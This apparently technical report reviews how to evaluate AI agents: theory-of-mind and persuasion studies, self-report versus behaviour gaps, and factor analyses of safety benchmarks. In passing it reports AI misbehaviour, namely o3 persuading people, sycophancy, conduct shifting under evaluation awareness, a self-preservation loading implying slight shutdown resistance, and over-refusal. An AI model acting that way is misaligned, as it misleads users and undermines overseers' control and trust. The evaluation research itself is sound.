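Rock, Paper, Scissors is very different from the work that agents do. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of theory of mind in a simulated household, where agents must find, move, open and close objects together. The benchmark has 300 tasks, nearly all for two or three agents. Each agent has private information, can't enter certain rooms and can send only a few messages. A task counts as solved if the objects end up in the right state. At the end of each episode, the agents also answer questions about what their partners know, such as what state another agent thinks the fridge is in.

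In one episode, agent 0 knows from the start that a picture frame belongs on cabinet 43 but can't enter the kitchen, where the cabinet is. It could have sent the cabinet number in turn 1, but it spends the first turns on other jobs. Agent 1, which doesn't know the right cabinet, guesses 40 and sends agent 2 to put the frame there. Agent 0 doesn't send the correct number until turn 16, when agent 2 has no messages left and the episode is nearly over.

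On the harder half of the benchmark, seven frontier models answered an average of 45.0% of the belief questions correctly on single runs and solved about 5% of the tasks. When success in all three runs was required, the belief score fell to about 16% and task success to 0.0%. The gap is large on either measure, but comparing 45.0% with 0.0% is less fair because it mixes the two. The zero also adds almost nothing to the 5% figure, because if the runs were independent, an agent with a 5% chance each time would succeed three times in a row on only about one in 8,000 tasks.

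The way Juneja and colleagues produced the hard tasks also widens the gap. A coding agent wrote new tasks after seeing examples, 90% of which current models had failed. This selects for tasks that are hard to complete, but not for belief questions that are hard to answer. On the standard half, where the share of failed examples was 80%, the models averaged about 19% on both measures. Gemini-Pro solved 39.2% of those tasks and answered 27.5% of the questions correctly. The average belief score rose from 19% on the standard half to 45% on the hard half, so the questions probably became easier while the tasks became harder. The claim that models know what their partners know but can't use that knowledge fits the hard half much better than the standard half.

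The models may also have failed because they were bad at handling a simulated household. To test for this, Juneja and colleagues first ran every task with all private information revealed to every agent, and rejected the task if the agents still failed. Without this check, 51% of the generated tasks were physically impossible. The check shows that agents can complete a task when they have all the information, but not that each of the seven models could do so reliably. Difficulty with the household is unlikely to be the main explanation for the Gemini models' failures, since they solved around 40% of the standard tasks. It could matter more for the weaker models, and Juneja and colleagues list it among the factors that future work should separate.

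They also read 40 failed episodes and attributed 37 to poor coordination of knowledge, including withheld facts and messages sent to the wrong partner. I trust the pattern more than the percentage. In one of their examples, an agent opens a fridge but never tells its partners. That is a real lapse, but it may not have caused the failure, because task success depends only on the physical state and the fridge was open.

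This evidence doesn't settle whether belief questions predict which model will do better. The hard half provides little evidence because all seven models score near the bottom of the scale. On the standard half, belief scores and task success have a rank correlation of 0.70, but three of the models had missing runs, which count as failures on both measures and so raise the correlation. Among the four models with complete runs, the correlation is −0.32, and four models are too few to support any conclusion.

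### Persuading people without asking what they think

An action test can isolate a skill that the target scenario does not need. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o3 with human persuaders in a game about three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of language models and the speed of their development. The persuader knows all nine effects and wants one particular proposal to win. The target knows only some of them. If the target learns two particular facts, it will switch to the persuader's proposal, but if it learns everything, it will choose a different one. A good persuader therefore has to find out what the target knows and values, and then disclose only the facts that help. In the "revealed" condition, the game shows the persuader what the target knows and values. In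 the "hidden" condition, the persuader has to ask.

Moore and colleagues used three kinds of target. The first was a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered no information and always chose the best proposal given the facts it had. The second was a person playing a role with assigned values, and the third was a person with their own values. The table shows how often the persuader won.

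| Target | Condition | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Program | Revealed | 65% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| Person with assigned values | Revealed | 66% | 35% |
| Person with own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| Person with own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% |

Against the program in the hidden condition, o3 did no better than a persuader who disclosed facts at random. It asked fewer questions than the human persuaders (4.7 per game versus 6.1) and disclosed about twice as many facts. When it could see what the program knew and valued, it did very well, so it could use the information but failed to collect it. Llama-3 had nearly the opposite problem, because it already knew its partner's next move but failed to use that knowledge. A low score on an action test could come from either problem.

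Against people, o3 hardly needed the information. It won about half of the hidden role-play games while asking an average of 0.4 questions. Moore and colleagues calculated that o3 would have won only 2% of these games if the program had made the choice after the same conversations. The same was true of the human persuaders' conversations, so humans also persuaded people by means other than careful, selective disclosure. One likely reason is that people volunteer what they want. They may also give way when two options look equally good to them, whereas the program always kept its first choice.

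This evidence covers only one model, and with human targets o3's lead was statistically significant only in the revealed condition. The 94% comes from just 18 games. Moore and colleagues accept that o3's failure with the program might reflect weak planning or memory, or a poor fit with such an unhelpful partner, rather than a lack of theory of mind.

An evaluator worried about manipulation who tested o3 only against the program would have concluded that it was a poor persuader whenever it had to discover its target's views. That conclusion would have been badly wrong about people, even though the test measured its component quite well.

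### Training the skill and watching the result

Despite that result, training experiments give a reason to keep theory of mind on the list of components. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) present SocialRL, a method for training small language models to negotiate on a user's behalf. In one part, a model with 4 billion parameters states what the other side wants, chooses its own move, and then predicts the reply. They scored the results in four negotiation games on a scale from 0 to 1.

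Merely instructing the model to follow these steps lowered its average result from 0.454 to 0.353. Training it on examples in which GPT-5.2 had written out all the steps raised the average to 0.546. Training on GPT-5.2's moves alone gave 0.500, so the written steps seem to have helped. More than half of the difference between the two training methods came from one game, in which the agents haggle over items listed on Craigslist. The comparison also doesn't show that reasoning about the other side helped, because the moves-only examples contained no written reasoning at all. A fairer control would have included reasoning of the same length about something else.

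Hua and colleagues then looked at which part of theory of mind was linked to better negotiation. Across the trained versions of the model, those that predicted the other side's next action more accurately also negotiated better. Accuracy in inferring what the other side wanted had little relation to the results. This is plausible, since a buyer can know a seller's preferences without knowing whether the seller will walk away from an offer of $150. But training raised next-action accuracy by about 30 percentage points, from roughly 54%, while preference accuracy only rose from about 62% to between 63% and 71%. Because preference accuracy changed so little, any link with the results would have been hard to detect. Training may also have improved prediction and negotiation separately.

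Hua and colleagues ask the model how the other side will respond to the move it is about to make, so the answer bears directly on whether to make it. Llama-2 was asked a different kind of question, which may explain why it predicted its partner almost perfectly but gained nothing from doing so. An evaluator who can only ask questions should probably prefer the kind Hua and colleagues use. For example, "What will the supplier do if you offer $90?" is closer to the decision than "What does the supplier want?"

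SocialRL also shows a limitation of action tests. In a separate experiment, Hua and colleagues trained the same small model by rewarding good outcomes in one game, then tested it in others. Training on the Craigslist game raised its result in Marketplace, another price negotiation, from 0.174 to 0.491. Training on calendar scheduling lowered its Craigslist result from 0.318 to 0.167. An apparently general negotiating skill may therefore be partly a habit that suits one kind of game, and an action test that uses the wrong game could mislead as badly as a questionnaire.

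### Asking the agent about itself

Self-report is the easiest test to set up, since the evaluator needs neither a scenario nor an answer key. Most early attempts gave language models personality questionnaires designed for people. When the answers failed to predict behaviour, one possible reason was that human traits are the wrong ones to ask a model about.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this explanation with 300 items about behavior particular to language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. Based on the answers, the items fell into five groups: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. The instrument did very well on the usual internal checks. Answers to the items within each group were highly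 consistent (a coefficient of at least 0.93, where 1 is perfect), and the same groups appeared when Contreras repeated the analysis on the other half of the runs.

Contreras then collected 2,500 replies from the same models to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them for the same five attributes. The average correlation between a model's self-report and its human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the ratings can't explain this low figure, because the ratings were consistent enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. People rated guardedness most consistently, yet its correlation with self-report was −0.14. Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, but its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70, and self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote.

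The format of the items also mattered. Some were direct questions about a tendency, and others described a situation and offered four responses. The models' rankings on the two kinds of item were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07, even when the items targeted the same tendency. Adding a situation to a self-report item therefore isn't enough to make it a test of behaviour.

A misleading questionnaire can be worse than an uninformative one. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models' scores on established human questionnaires about sexism, racism and moral values with their behaviour on a related task for each. For sexism, they counted gender-stereotyped words in reference letters. For racism, they checked whether a model recommended better-off neighbourhoods to white users than to Black users. For moral values,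 they looked at the advice a model gave on everyday dilemmas.

The models' questionnaire scores correlated with each other much as people's do. The correlation between sexism and racism scores, for instance, was 0.47. But the scores were at best weakly related to behaviour, and for sexism and racism the relation was negative, so models that scored as less prejudiced tended to behave worse. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt question about women triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter doesn't. That seems right to me, although they used only one task for each attribute, and counting words such as "warm" is a rough measure of sexism.

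The best case for self-report comes from Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions in a specific task, rather than about their general character, and then gave them the task. The questions and the task were in the same conversation in some runs and in separate conversations in others. Each model ran under 54 combinations of settings, such as the system prompt and the amount of randomness. Each correlation below was calculated across those combinations for each model, then averaged over the models. The last column compares the models' behaviour between the two kinds of run.

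| Behaviour | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one kind of run and the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |

Separate conversations are the realistic case, since a deployed agent won't have the evaluator's questionnaire in its context. Self-reported honesty still largely predicts behaviour there. For implicit bias the relationship is reversed: a model tended to show more stereotyped associations in the settings where it stated a stronger intention to avoid them. Kocielnik and colleagues expected this reversal from research on people, but an evaluator who didn't would draw the wrong conclusion. For sycophancy the relationship disappears. The last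 column shows that the models behaved differently without the questionnaire, which suggests that it had been changing the behaviour it was supposed to predict.

Even the honesty result is of limited use for comparing models. A model's self-report and behaviour shift together when its settings change, but this doesn't show that a model that scores higher than its rivals is more honest. The averages also hide large differences between models. Over all four tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations, while Qwen 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

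### Choosing the form

The evaluator should test a component in the way the agent will use it in the target scenario. If an agent will only advise a human negotiator on what the supplier is likely to do, questions may be enough, and Riemer and colleagues accept this for systems that provide insight and leave decisions to people. If the agent will negotiate by itself, the evaluator needs an action test, preferably with partners like the ones it will meet. The evaluator should give weight to self-report only for a behaviour where someone has already checked it against what similar models do in separate conversations. Otherwise, self-report can at most suggest what to test next.

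An action test is easier to interpret alongside a question test and a run in which the evaluator tells the agent what the supplier will accept. If an agent predicts 90% of the supplier's replies when asked, but still gets poor deals when told what the supplier will accept, it has trouble using what it knows. Asking it more questions about the supplier won't reveal this problem.

Some warning signs suggest that a test measures how an agent talks about a skill and not the skill itself:

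- **The answers depend on the layout.** When Jung and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the items on the sexism questionnaire.
- **The test agrees only with other tests of the same form.** Several questionnaires about commitment-keeping may agree because they all draw on the same polished self-description. The evaluator needs at least one case in which keeping a promise costs the agent something.
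- **A new persona changes the score but not the conduct.** Kocielnik and colleagues gave models character descriptions to adopt. The models' self-reports generally became more consistent between conversations, but no model whose self-reports had failed to predict its behaviour improved enough to make them useful.
- **Language-model judges find the score more convincing than people do.** In the study by Contreras, self-reported responsiveness had a correlation of 0.53 with the ratings of language-model judges but only 0.18 with those of people. With 25 models the difference is only just significant, but it is a good reason not to let one language model's opinion of another stand in for a check on behaviour.

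## Finding out whether scores group by skill or by scenario

Commitment-keeping items written for the supplier negotiation may rank models differently from those written for meeting scheduling, even though both sets carry the same name. One reason to suspect this is that training Hua and colleagues' negotiation model on calendar scheduling made it worse at haggling. If scores depend mostly on the scenario, a results table with one column per skill is misleading. So the evaluator has to find out whether the scores that rise and fall together across the model panel are those that share a skill or those that share a scenario.

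### The factor model

In the simplest version of factor analysis, a single unobserved variable, or factor, lies behind all the scores. Model i's score on test j is then

scoreᵢⱼ = λⱼ × Fᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Fᵢ is the model's standing on the factor, and λⱼ is the test's loading, which measures how strongly the score depends on the factor. The error eᵢⱼ covers everything else, including noise and anything specific to that test. If the scores and the factor each have a variance of 1, the loading is the correlation between the test and the factor, and the correlation between any two tests should equal the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 imply correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. The factor accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the variance in the first test.

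The analyst estimates the loadings from the correlations between tests. Twelve tests give 66 correlations. To decide how many factors to keep, the analyst uses the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. Each eigenvalue is the amount of variance along one direction in the data, in units of one test's variance, so the eigenvalues of 12 tests add up to 12. An old rule is to keep every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, but random scores also produce such eigenvalues by chance. To correct for this, John Horn proposed parallel analysis in 1965. The analyst simulates many random datasets of the same size and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds a threshold, usually the 95th percentile of the random eigenvalues of the same rank.

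The analyst then rotates the factors, turning their axes until each test loads heavily on one factor and lightly on the other, which makes the factors easier to name. With two factors, this doesn't change the fit, because any pair of axes in the plane they define reproduces the correlations equally well. Some rotation methods keep the factors uncorrelated, while others let them correlate. Rotation also redistributes variance among the factors, so the first factor's share of the variance before rotation can't be compared with its share afterwards.

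Finally, the analyst checks how well the factors reproduce the correlations. One common index is the root mean square error of approximation:

RMSEA = √((χ² − df) / (df × (n − 1)))

Here χ² measures the misfit, n is the number of AI models in the panel, and df is the number of correlations minus the number of free parameters. By convention, a root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) below 0.06 indicates a close fit. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the statistical model fits than one in which no tests correlate, and analysts usually want at least 0.95.

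### Crossing every skill with every scenario

This procedure can't separate skills from scenarios if the evaluator has tested each skill in only one scenario. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a design that can separate them, called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. The evaluator measures every trait by every method and compares the correlations. Here the traits are skills and the methods are scenarios, though a method could also be a form of test or a judge.

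The invented evaluation might produce the following correlations across models. The figures in brackets are the correlations between two runs of the same test.

| | Commitment, negotiation | Sharing, negotiation | Commitment, scheduling | Sharing, scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment, negotiation | (0.80) | | | |
| Sharing, negotiation | 0.55 | (0.80) | | |
| Commitment, scheduling | 0.25 | 0.15 | (0.80) | |
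| Sharing, scheduling | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.55 | (0.80) |

Scores group more by scenario than by skill. Commitment-keeping scores in the negotiation and in scheduling correlate at only 0.25, while scores for two different skills in the same scenario correlate at 0.55. If the tests measured skills, the first correlation would be the higher one. Scores still group slightly by skill, because 0.25 is higher than the 0.15 correlation between scores that share neither skill nor scenario.

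Subtracting the values in the table gives a rough breakdown of the variance in a single score. General performance, which all scores share, accounts for 0.15. Skill adds 0.10 (0.25 − 0.15) and scenario adds 0.40 (0.55 − 0.15). Another 0.15 is stable but specific to one skill in one scenario, and the remaining 0.20 is noise. Only a tenth of the variance in a column headed "commitment-keeping" would therefore reflect that skill itself.

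Suppose the same pattern held for all four skills in all three scenarios. The eigenvalues of the 12 scores would be 4.05, 1.95 and 1.95, followed by nine values of 0.65 or less. Three factors would stand out, and after rotation each would correspond to the four tests from one scenario. But with only 20 models, parallel analysis would probably keep just the first factor, because random scores on 12 tests for 20 models typically give a second eigenvalue of about 2. The evaluator would then report a single factor of general cooperativeness, even though the data came from three scenario factors and a modest general one.

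### Assessment centres

Employers ran into this problem decades ago. In an assessment centre, job candidates do several exercises, such as a role play and a group discussion, and trained assessors rate them on the same list of skills after each exercise. Paul Sackett and George Dreher factor-analysed the ratings from three such centres in 1982 and found that the ratings grouped by exercise instead of by skill. Critics objected that the analysis was inappropriate and the centres unusual. A follow-up study, *A further examination of the constructs underlying assessment center ratings*, reported the same pattern in two new data sets and in three studies by other researchers.

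*The Relevance of Emotional Intelligence in Personnel Selection* gives a small example of the pattern. Parallel analysis of the ratings suggested two components, which explained 38% and 31% of the variance after rotation. All the ratings from the interview and the role play loaded highly on one component, and all the ratings from the group exercise loaded highly on the other.

In 2001 Filip Lievens and James Conway challenged the consensus with a reanalysis of 34 matrices that attributed 34% of the variance to skills and 34% to exercises. *Revised estimates of dimension and exercise variance components* (Lance, Lambert and colleagues, 2004), which Lievens and Conway co-wrote, traced this result to the 2001 model's assumption that exercises were unrelated. If a candidate did well in both the role play and the group discussion, the model could attribute this only to the candidate's skills.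 But overall performance in one exercise correlated with performance in another at about 0.42. After allowing for this, the 2004 paper attributed 52% of the variance to exercises and 14% to skills.

Even the 14% overstates how much the scores reflect separate skills, because it comes from a single factor for all-round performance. A model with a separate factor for each skill gave usable estimates in only two of the data sets. Lance and colleagues concede that nobody knows the true model behind ratings from real centres, so the exact split depends on which assumptions a reader accepts.

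Later studies estimated every source of variance at once, including the assessors. In *Assessment centers do not measure competencies*, Dewberry (2024) reviews the four he considers sound. The shares of variance below apply after averaging each skill's ratings across exercises, as employers usually do.

| Centre | General performance | Exercise | Skill | Skill in one exercise | Unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
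| Retail applicants, New Zealand (2005) | 32% | 34% | 2% | not estimated | 32% |
| Government staff, United States (2013) | 34% | 23% | 2% | 15% | 26% |
| Managers, South-East Asia (2016) | 53% | 25% | 1% | 9% | 11% |
| Police, United Kingdom (2022) | 36% | 36% | 1% | 2% | 25% |

Dewberry concludes that employers should stop using the centres to measure separate skills. The figures support him on skill profiles, since the ratings provide almost no basis for reporting that a candidate is strong on planning but weak on communication. But the figures don't show that the ratings are unrelated to skill. If good planners also tend to be good communicators, this kind of analysis counts what the two skills share as general performance, and counts only the differences between a candidate's skills as effects of skill.

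Some researchers still argue that scores partly reflect a few broad skills. Hoffman, Melchers and colleagues (2011) found support in four samples for a model that combines broad skill factors, exercise factors and a general factor (*Exercises and Dimensions Are the Currency of Assessment Centers*). The share of the variation in scores that each explained varied widely between assessment centres.

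Assessment centres nevertheless predict job performance rather well, as Lance and colleagues point out. The exercises resemble the job, so a candidate who handles a simulated complaint well will probably handle real ones well. Component tests for AI agents could likewise predict performance in the target scenario because they resemble it rather than because they isolate a skill.

### Honesty in children, and the case for adding tests up

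In the late 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave about 11,000 American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal in classrooms, at home, in party games and in athletic contests. In one test, children marked their own papers without knowing that the researchers had copied their answers. Correlations between tests of honesty averaged only about 0.2. A child who cheated on a spelling test might well return money that was not theirs. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was a set of habits tied to particular situations rather than a general trait.

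Half a century later, Seymour Epstein and other psychologists replied that one test is simply a poor sample of a child's conduct, as one question would be a poor test of arithmetic. Adding tests together lets their peculiarities cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of a total of k tests with an average correlation of r:

Reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For ten tests that correlate at 0.2, this is 2/2.8, or 0.71, so a child's total over ten honesty tests would agree fairly well with their total over ten others. Reaching 0.90 would take 36 tests.

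The reply is correct, but it helps less with this report's problem than it seems to, because a target scenario is a single situation rather than an average of ten. If the ten tests and a new situation all correlate with one another at 0.2, the total score on the tests correlates only 0.38 with behaviour in the new situation. Adding more such tests could never raise that above √0.2, or about 0.45. A total score can therefore measure a child's general honesty well but is much worse at predicting whether the child will cheat on a particular spelling test.

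The formula also doesn't show what the tests have in common. In the invented evaluation, ten tests of different skills, all set in the negotiation, would correlate with each other at 0.55 and give a total with a reliability of 0.92. Ten tests of commitment-keeping in ten different scenarios would correlate at 0.25 and give a total with a reliability of only 0.77. The first total is more reliable, but it mostly measures how a model negotiates.

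Kuncel and Sackett (2014), in *Resolving the Assessment Center Construct Validity Problem (as We Know It)*, argue that a rating from one assessment centre exercise is only a step towards an overall rating of the skill, so critics should judge the overall rating. In the invented figures, averaging each skill over three scenarios raises the skill's own share of the variance from 10% to 20%, and averaging over thirty would raise it to 36%. But general performance's share grows just as fast, from 15% to 30% and then 55%, because averaging reduces scenario effects but not general performance. Two skills averaged over many scenarios would therefore still correlate at about 0.6. Dewberry makes the same point about Kuncel and Sackett's own result, noting that combined ratings are reliable but that general performance dominates them.

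### One alignment factor or three?

Two studies from 2026 applied these methods to the safety-related behaviour of language models and reached opposite conclusions.

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, among them sycophancy, power-seeking and protecting privacy. In one scenario, a user wants help polishing the finances of a business that loses $90 on every customer, and brings up WeWork's losses and past fundraising successes when the model objects. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each conversation from 1 to 5. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.54 between behaviours. The first component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second 7.8%, and only the first was retained after parallel analysis. Petrova and Burden call this first component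 a general alignment factor and compare it to the general factor in human intelligence.

The paper supports the finding with several statistics that mostly repeat one another. If 37 scores correlate at 0.54 on average, the first component has to explain at least 55% of the variance. Putting the same average into the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.978, the coefficient the paper reports as evidence that the behaviours measure one construct. But a high coefficient doesn't rule out several constructs. Two unrelated groups of 18 tests, with correlations of 0.6 inside each group, would together have a coefficient of 0.94.

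One behaviour, self-preservation, had a negative loading of −0.11, and Petrova and Burden suggest that it may be opposed to general alignment. With 24 models, a correlation of that size has a 95% interval from about −0.49 to 0.30, so it is compatible with no relationship. Petrova and Burden also seem to read the sign backwards, because they describe generally well-behaved models as less self-preserving. In their rubric, a 5 on self-preservation means that the model supports human control over shutdown, so a negative loading would mean that these models resisted shutdown slightly more.

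Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, worked with eight existing benchmarks. They first estimated each model's level on each benchmark with a standard formula from item response theory:

P(pass) = σ(a × (θ − b))

The model's level is θ, the item's difficulty is *b*, and *a* is how sharply the item separates models above that difficulty from models below it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues factor-analysed the eight levels of each of 134 models. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Two factors explained 69%, with a CFI of 0.88, and three explained 77%, with a CFI of 0.97.

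| Factor | Benchmarks | How the benchmark scores a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end | Language-model judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching of set phrases |

OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Its scores had correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 with scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests. This trade-off is good evidence that safety scores don't all rise together, but it isn't evidence for a second factor, because a single inclination to refuse could produce it, as with the refusal scores of Desai and colleagues. The evidence for more than one factor comes from the other two rows, especially the one for truthfulness, which had a correlation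 of 0.01 with refusal strictness.

The last column of the table weakens that case because the benchmarks that group together are also scored in similar ways. All four on the first factor rely on language-model judges, and both on the third are scored by searching for set phrases, so a model that declines in unusual words could lose marks on both. With one scoring method per benchmark, nobody can tell whether a factor reflects the benchmarks' content or their scoring method, which is the problem Campbell and Fiske's design was meant to solve.

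The count of three factors is also uncertain. The three-factor model has 21 free parameters to fit 28 correlations, and two of the factors rest on two benchmarks each. RMSEA never indicated a close fit, and one version of parallel analysis retained only two factors. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also analysed the individual items and found that adding a second dimension improved predictions of unseen models' answers about twice as much as adding a third. Their firm conclusion is "at least two" factors.

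### Why the two studies disagree

The most important difference is probably what the scores reward. Petrova and Burden give their top mark only to replies that are both appropriate and helpful, so a model that refuses everything can't earn it. Their judge weighs caution against usefulness within each score. Such scores might form one factor even if the two conflict, just as a student's grades for "good essays" might even if brevity and thoroughness conflict. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' benchmarks score caution and usefulness separately, and the trade-off appears as a negative correlation.

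Scores on different behaviours may also agree because one model, Claude, judged all 37. A judge with a good overall impression of a reply may score it higher on everything, as human assessors are known to do. Petrova and Burden compared Claude with human judges on 50 conversations, and their scores correlated at 0.84. But Claude and the people rarely cited the same failings to justify their scores, with an F1 score for agreement of 0.11, where 1 is perfect. We would expect this pattern if both were scoring a general impression. Scores from OpenAI and Google judges correlated with Claude's at 0.77 and 0.72, so the impression isn't unique to Claude.

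A direct test of the judge's influence would correlate one judge's scores for one behaviour with another judge's scores for a different behaviour. If the average correlation fell from 0.54 to 0.30, nearly half of it would have come from using the same judge for both behaviours. Petrova and Burden had three judges score about 450 conversations, which is too few for this test because 24 models and 37 behaviours make 888 combinations.

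The panel is also small. With 24 models, random data produce a first eigenvalue of 5.34 at the 95th percentile, and later random eigenvalues are large as well. The observed first eigenvalue was 22.28 out of a total of 37, which left 14.72 for all the others, while random data would leave more than 31. A second factor therefore had to exceed a threshold based on data with about twice as much variance left after the first factor, so a real one could easily have been missed.

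A much larger study of capability shows that this worry is realistic. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. The first component explained 62% of the variance (an eigenvalue of 11.70 out of 19), about the same share as in Petrova and Burden's study, yet parallel analysis kept five factors. A dominant first component can therefore exist alongside several others, but a small panel may not reveal them.

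Similar training could also produce a general factor without any common disposition inside the models. Suppose half the models came from developers who invest heavily in safety training, and this training raised scores on every behaviour by two standard deviations. Any two behaviours would then correlate at 0.5 across the whole panel, even if they were unrelated within each half. That is close to the 0.54 that Petrova and Burden observed. Their panel has such a divide, as closed models averaged 4.05 and open ones 3.41, and they acknowledge that developers' similar training methods might explain the factor. A correlation that comes from training may not hold for models from a developer who trains for honesty but neglects privacy.

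The last possible explanation for the alignment factor is capability. Across the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the factor correlated with capability at 0.72. Petrova and Burden infer that capability explains about 52% of the factor's variance, but with so few models the interval for the correlation runs from about 0.39 to 0.88, so the share could be between 16% and 78%. If 0.72 is right and capability affects the behaviours only through the factor, removing capability's effect would lower the average correlation between behaviours from 0.54 to roughly 0.33, leaving a considerably weaker general factor.

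So neither study establishes how many kinds of alignment there are. A single factor fairly summarises how one judge rates the overall conduct of 24 models. It gives little assurance that a model with a high average will also do well on a behaviour nobody has tested, although Petrova and Burden suggest this kind of prediction as one of its uses.

### What factor studies of capability add

Researchers have factor-analysed capability benchmarks for longer, and they also disagree. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors across 29 models, while Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a general factor that explained 66% of the variance across 591 models.

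Kearns suspected that such general factors mostly reflect the size of the models. The subtask scores in his data correlated at 0.64 on average, and at 0.48 after he removed the part that size could predict. An ordinary factor model produced one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance. Kearns then fitted what he calls the structured capabilities model, in which size influences several capabilities and these in turn influence the scores:

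capability = w × log(size) + residual
transformed score = loadings × capabilities + error

The transformation, log((score − c)/(1 − score)), where c is the score from guessing, stretches the scale near both ends. On a task with two options, a rise from 55% to 60% counts for twice as much as one from 75% to 80%. With this model, the dominant factor split into three, which account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The three factors roughly correspond to simple parsing and counting, reasoning with some feel for language, and keeping track of many steps.

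Kearns concludes that including size showed the general factor to be an illusion. But his own comparison indicates that the transformation to a curved scale broke up the factor, and that size contributed very little. When he kept the transformation but left size out, the split was 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with size included. His model also predicted held-out subtasks with a lower average error than a rival based on principal components (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was well within what chance could produce.

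The same caution applies to alignment scores, which also have a floor and a ceiling. In Petrova and Burden's data, the average score for behaving properly when aware of an evaluation was 4.83 out of 5. That behaviour had one of the lowest loadings, 0.37, perhaps only because nearly every model had reached the top of the scale.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. Some tests with similar formats loaded on different factors. For example, GPQA and TriviaQA both consist of questions with factual answers, but GPQA loaded on a factor for graduate-level reasoning, while TriviaQA loaded mainly on one for reading long documents. This suggests that scores can group by the skill a task requires. But the factors still partly reflect format. Nearly all the tests that define the first factor require the model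 to choose a label, while most of those that define the third require it to write an answer or a summary.

Maimon and colleagues settled on eight factors by keeping those with eigenvalues above 1 and aiming to explain 85% of the variance, not by parallel analysis. All eight reappeared when they left out 30% of the models, so the factors were stable in that respect. But the factor closest to the subject of this report, social and ethical judgment, is one of the weakest. Its highest loading is 0.38, for a test of recognising offensive comments, so it explains about 14% of the variance in the test that defines it best, far less than a reader would expect from its label.

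Maimon and colleagues also compared the factors with people's preferences in Chatbot Arena. For the 13 models in both datasets, the average of the eight skill scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the Arena ratings. A plain average of the 44 benchmark scores had a higher correlation, about 0.86, so factors can describe scores well without improving prediction.

### Designing the check for a small panel

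With 20 models, the evaluator in the invented example would do better to fix the design in advance, test all four skills in all three scenarios, and compare average correlations than to use an exploratory analysis to decide how many factors there are. The 12 scores give three groups of correlations to average: 12 between the same skill in different scenarios, 18 between different skills in the same scenario, and 36 between scores that share neither. A single correlation of 0.25 from 20 models has an interval from about −0.22 to 0.62, which is too wide to be useful, but the difference between two of these averages is usually more stable. Resampling whole model families, as Desai and colleagues did, gives a reliable margin of error for that difference. At least two judges should score each scenario, so that differences between judges aren't mistaken for differences between skills.

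If the same-scenario average turns out higher, adding more items in the same three scenarios won't help. Three hundred commitment-keeping items spread over 30 scenarios would measure the skill much better than a hundred in each of three. If the evaluator cares about only one target, such as the supplier negotiation, it takes less work to follow the assessment centres and set the component tests in a scenario that closely resembles it.

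## Checking that a score means the same thing in every framing

An evaluator who sets the component tests in the supplier negotiation still has to choose between the colleague framing and the rival framing. Suppose a model scores 60 for commitment-keeping in the colleague framing and 45 in the rival framing. The model may be less committed to its promises when it deals with a rival, or the rival version may be a harder test of the same commitment. Until the evaluator knows which, they can't compare a 60 from the colleague framing with a 50 from the rival framing.

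### The definition and its levels

Psychologists face the same problem when they translate a questionnaire or compare the test results of men and women. They still rely on the definition of measurement invariance that Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, set out:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

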